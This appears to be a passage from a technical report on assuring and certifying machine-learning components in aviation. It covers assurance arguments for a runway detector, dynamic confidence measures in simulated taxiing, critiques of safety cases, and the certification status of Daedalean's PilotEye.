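Most of this evidence would also serve EASA's process. AMLAS adds an explicit argument at each stage, including the reasons for thinking the evidence sufficient. But it starts from a safety requirement set by somebody else. If the hazard analysis omitted the case of a taxiway marked as the runway, a team could complete all six stages without noticing the omission.

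The Overarching Properties came from an attempt to simplify the existing standards. In the 2010s a group convened by the FAA tried to state the few things that any approved system must have, whatever process produced it. Michael Holloway of NASA explained the result in 2019. There are three properties:

- Intent: the defined behaviour is correct and complete with respect to the behaviour people want.
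- Correctness: the implementation follows that definition under foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: any part of the implementation that the definition does not require has no unacceptable impact.

An applicant would argue for each property in a way that suits the product. For the runway detector, intent is hard to show because the images are part of the definition of the intended behaviour. Correctness can be shown only if that definition includes a permitted error rate. Innocuity is the hardest to show. It amounts to EASA's goal of showing that a model has no unintended behaviour, and no current method achieves this for a large network.

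### A short case for the runway detector

Suppose the detector is used only in daylight at a fixed list of airports and does not operate the controls. The top claim is that its errors add acceptably little to the risk of a landing accident. The strategy is to consider missed runways and wrongly marked runways separately, then add the claims that both depend on.

| Claim | Evidence | Support |
|---|---|---|
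| A. The ODD lists every condition that matters | Expert review, with explanation maps to suggest omissions | Weak, because people may overlook a condition |
| B. The test approaches represent the ODD | Coverage measures and comparisons of distributions | Good for listed conditions |
| C. The detector misses at most one runway in 10,000 approaches | 30,000 independent approaches without a miss | Good if A and B hold |
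| D. Slight noise or blur moves the corners only within limits | Disturbance tests, and proofs around selected images | Partial |
| E. The stated position error holds on 99% of approaches | Conformal calibration on separate landings | Good in familiar conditions |
| F. The system rejects a wrongly marked runway | Conventional comparison with the satellite position | Good while satellite guidance is accurate |
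| G. The system stops using the detector outside the ODD | Checks of distance and angle, and an OOD detector | Good for measured limits, weak for unfamiliar scenes |
| H. The airborne code matches the trained model | Comparison on the target computer | Good on the inputs compared |
| I. The detector has no unintended behaviour | Nothing that covers all inputs | Unsupported |

Claim I would have a diamond under it in the diagram. The applicant could try to omit it by arguing that C limits how often the detector misses a runway and F contains the more dangerous error. Durand and colleagues similarly treat the model as a black box and consider explanation useful for debugging but unnecessary for certification. In their view, an applicant needs traceable records of only the finished model and the test set kept from the developers. This approach shortens the argument but makes it depend far more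 on A and B. If the test set contains no newly resurfaced runways, nothing else in such a case is likely to reveal that the detector relies on tyre marks.

Uncertainty also accumulates. Suppose the top claim depends on all eight claims, A to H, and the applicant is 95 per cent sure of each one. If the doubts are independent, the probability that all eight are true is 66 per cent, and in the worst case it is 60 per cent. In 2017 Graydon and Holloway showed that more elaborate techniques for calculating confidence from an argument can give implausible results, and recommended further validation before anyone used them to decide whether to field a critical system. A reviewer would learn more from asking which claim is weakest. Here it is A, which more testing on the listed conditions would not strengthen.

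### Updating assurance in operation

An assurance case describes a system under the conditions its authors expected, while a dynamic assurance case changes as the system and its surroundings change. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* distinguishes updates to the written argument from updates to a numerical measure of confidence. Engineers should revise the argument between missions, at planned points, because it is meant for people to read. Since a computer can use the confidence value, the system can recalculate it continuously during a mission.

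The researchers demonstrated the second kind in a flight simulator, on an uncrewed aircraft that taxis with a version of TaxiNet. They calculated the probability that the nose wheel was less than 2 metres from the centreline. To do this they divided the runway's width into nine strips, seven of them within the limit, and used a dynamic Bayesian network, a model that updates probabilities at each time step. It combines three kinds of information:

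- the aircraft's probable position a moment earlier, with the position and heading estimates that the controller used to steer;
- the current image, from which 280 decision trees estimate the probability of each strip;
- the result of an OOD detector, because an unusual image is poor evidence of where the aircraft is.

The confidence figure is the sum of the probabilities of the seven inner strips. The model can also forecast this figure a few steps ahead without new images, which would give the system time to slow down.

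When the observations differ from the data used to build the model, the model spreads the probability evenly over the nine strips, which the researchers consider an advantage. Seven of those strips are within the limit, so the confidence that the aircraft is within the limit would be 78 per cent even in completely unfamiliar conditions. A system set to stop the aircraft at 70 per cent would therefore not respond. If the probability were spread evenly over the width of a 45-metre runway, the confidence would be 9 per cent. The decision trees and the taxiing network learned from different samples of the same simulated airports, weather and times of day, so they may fail together.

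The researchers left the use of such figures in an evolving assurance case to future work. Their follow-up paper, *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, connects safety indicators measured in service to the risk assessment behind the case, again for taxiing.

A simple version for the runway detector would need only a counter. Suppose the detector's assurance case assumes that the monitor rejects one approach in 200, but an airline records 12 rejections in 1,000 approaches instead of the expected five or so. If the assumption were true and the approaches were independent, the chance of 12 or more rejections would be only about 0.5 per cent. The manufacturer should then reopen claims A and B, even though no approach has ended badly.

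### The charge of confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued in 2011 that safety cases invite confirmation bias. Someone who sets out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is safe and explain away any evidence that it isn't. She wanted engineers to look instead for ways the system could be dangerous, as they do in hazard analysis.

Critics often cite the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger of fuel reaching hot pipes. The people who prepared the safety case had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, and they had treated the case as paperwork.

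Defenders reply that a biased team can also tick off a list of objectives, and that an explicit argument at least gives an outsider something to challenge. Haddon-Cave himself wanted safety cases shortened and renamed "risk cases", not abolished. Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0*, from 2020, builds the search for counter-evidence into the method. Authors record "defeaters", reasons a claim might be false, and show how they answered each one. Obvious defeaters for Claim C include that the 30,000 approaches may come from only 12 airports, or that someone may have removed blurred images before the test.

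This answers Leveson's objection only if the people looking for defeaters want to find them. The developer of a learned component chooses the test conditions, the thresholds and which explanation maps to include, so there is more room for bias than with conventional code. An authority could reduce this bias by giving a separate team the budget and data to challenge the case, and by asking to see the defeaters that changed the design. A list of 50 easily dismissed defeaters would be a warning sign.

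### Runway signs and low-criticality networks

Some researchers have avoided the need for a new kind of argument by working within the existing standards. In 2021 Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel concluded that a low-criticality (level D) learned system can meet every objective of the current airborne standards, provided the machine-learning workflow satisfies certain assumptions. At level D, DO-178C requires tests against the high-level requirements, but not structural coverage or verification of source code against detailed requirements. Most of the conflict between trained networks and the standard concerns those last two activities, so it does not arise at this level.

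The result shows that the standard requires little at level D. A network that misreads one sign in ten could satisfy all the objectives if its requirements allowed that error rate, although the developers would still have to justify the rate in the safety assessment.

The same group applied the workflow to a network that detects and classifies airport signs, first at level D. *Runway Sign Classifier*, published in 2023, upgrades the system to level C using two redundant, dissimilar networks and data-management techniques specific to machine learning. Christensen and colleagues cite this work as evidence that learned components are compatible with conventional development assurance up to level C, and add that higher levels need dedicated methods.

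The step from level D to level C relies on the practice of developing independent items to a lower level, which would exempt each network from the level C objectives it cannot meet. EASA does not allow this within an AI/ML constituent, so a European applicant could not claim level C by copying the design. The applicant would also have to measure how often the two networks fail together, for example on a sign half covered by snow. The classifier is a research case study, and no authority has approved it based on that work.

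### PilotEye and Ailumina Vista

An authority can write a special condition when a product has a novel feature that the ordinary airworthiness rules do not cover. EASA issued one, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems*, in final form on 19 April 2022. It requires applicants to follow the agency's first concept paper, which covers Level 1 systems. EASA has since stated that its first two concept papers already apply to certification projects through special conditions, so the guidance is binding on applicants in those projects.

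The best-documented project is a traffic detector from Daedalean, the Swiss company that wrote the early neural-network studies with EASA. The second of those studies used the detector as its example, according to AVweb's *Daedalean and EASA Conclude Second Project*. In July 2021, the American avionics manufacturer Avidyne announced that it and Daedalean would develop and certify the detector for small aircraft as PilotEye (Avidyne, 2021). The system uses a camera and a neural network to look for other aircraft, including gliders and drones that transmit no position, and alerts the pilot, who decides what to do. Daedalean developed a helicopter version called Ailumina Vista.

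In December 2021 Avidyne applied to the FAA for a supplemental type certificate, which approves a change to an existing aircraft type, with EASA validating the work concurrently. *Artificial Intelligence for Flight Control and Situational Awareness*, from Future Transport News, reports that the target was DAL C. *Situational Intelligence Empowering Pilots, Enabling Uncrewed Flight*, a 2025 promotional article in AIN, gives the same level for Ailumina Vista and mentions several week-long visits by both authorities to Daedalean's offices.

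These visits included the first two of the four audits in the usual FAA scheme. The four review plans, development, verification and final results, in that order. AOPA's *Daedalean PilotEye*, from the magazine of an American pilots' association, reports that the technology passed the first two and that the third would begin in summer 2025. Those passes suggest that the authorities found the planned approach workable and saw it being followed. The evidence most specific to a learned component, such as its measured error rate and its performance on unfamiliar scenes, is reviewed mainly in the third audit.

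The expected approval date slipped repeatedly. An early roadmap from Daedalean put certification of the traffic detector in 2023, with an upgrade to DAL B for emergency automatic landing in 2024. That second step would now fall outside EASA's limits. Avidyne's founder told Aerospace Testing International that the system's novelty put the date at risk. Warwick's *Machine Learning Advances Toward Certification For Cockpit Use* later reported that Daedalean expected approval by the end of 2024 or early in 2025. By August 2025 the company was aiming for the end of that year, its chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, said in *Inside Daedalean’s push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era* (Scerri, 2025). An EASA manager later said approval was possible early in 2026, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*.

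None of these reports explains the delays in detail. The authorities were developing their approach during the project, and Gouverneur told AOPA that no one had begun testing the new concepts in practice before then. A first applicant in that position has to produce evidence while helping to decide what evidence is needed.

Destinus, a European manufacturer of uncrewed aircraft and missiles, announced in January 2026 that it had completed its purchase of Daedalean for 180 million Swiss francs. Destinus (2026) promised to keep supporting civil aviation but stressed military uses, and put Gouverneur in charge of military programmes. It is unclear whether this slowed the civil project.

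The same press release calls Daedalean's technology "certified" but names no certificate, approval date or authority. This does not establish an approval, particularly since the company had been aiming for its first certificate only months earlier. In September 2026 AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* described the agency's rulemaking and ten competing AI projects without mentioning an approved learned system. That omission is only weak evidence against an approval, because the article was about other matters. The FAA and EASA publish lists of supplemental type certificates, and an entry there would confirm an approval. Without one, the public accounts of PilotEye and Ailumina Vista are evidence only of an application at DAL C, two completed audits and a third that was due to start.

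### Other possible approvals

Traffic detection was one candidate for the first approval. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, reported that the first AI applications might instead appear in runway overrun awareness and alerting systems, which warn a crew that the aircraft may not stop before the end of the runway. AIN's *Runway Overrun System Approved for Embraer’s E2 Airliner by EASA* (July 2026) reported that EASA had approved such a system, which Brazil's authority had already certified.

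The Embraer system may not use machine learning. AIN describes "predictive algorithms", and a prediction need not come from a learned model. An aircraft that touches down at 70 metres per second and slows by 2 metres per second every second needs 70²/(2 × 2), or 1,225 metres, to stop. Conventional software can adjust that distance for wind and a wet surface and compare it with the remaining runway. Without evidence that developers trained part of the system on data, we can't count its approval as the first of a learned function or use it to infer how EASA judges learned components.

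In air traffic management, controllers have used the explanation displays described earlier only in research trials. No published approval identifies a learned air traffic function together with its assurance level. Some learned software may still be in use, because a function with no safety effect needs no development assurance, and authorities may have no record of it. Such use would not help an applicant at level C, since nobody would have had to accept any evidence about the model.

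### Maturity of the cases and workflows

The Overarching Properties state what an applicant must show but not which method to use, so they have no grade. The two audits that PilotEye passed do not raise any method to step 4.

| Method | Maturity step | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance argument in GSN | 2 | ACAS Xu hybrid |
| AMLAS | 1 | General method for autonomous systems |
| Confidence recalculated in operation | 2 | Simulated taxiing |
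| Existing standards applied to a level D network | 2 | Runway signs |
| Two dissimilar networks for a level C function | 2 | Runway signs |
| EASA's learning assurance under a special condition | 3 | SC-AI-01, in certification projects without a confirmed approval |
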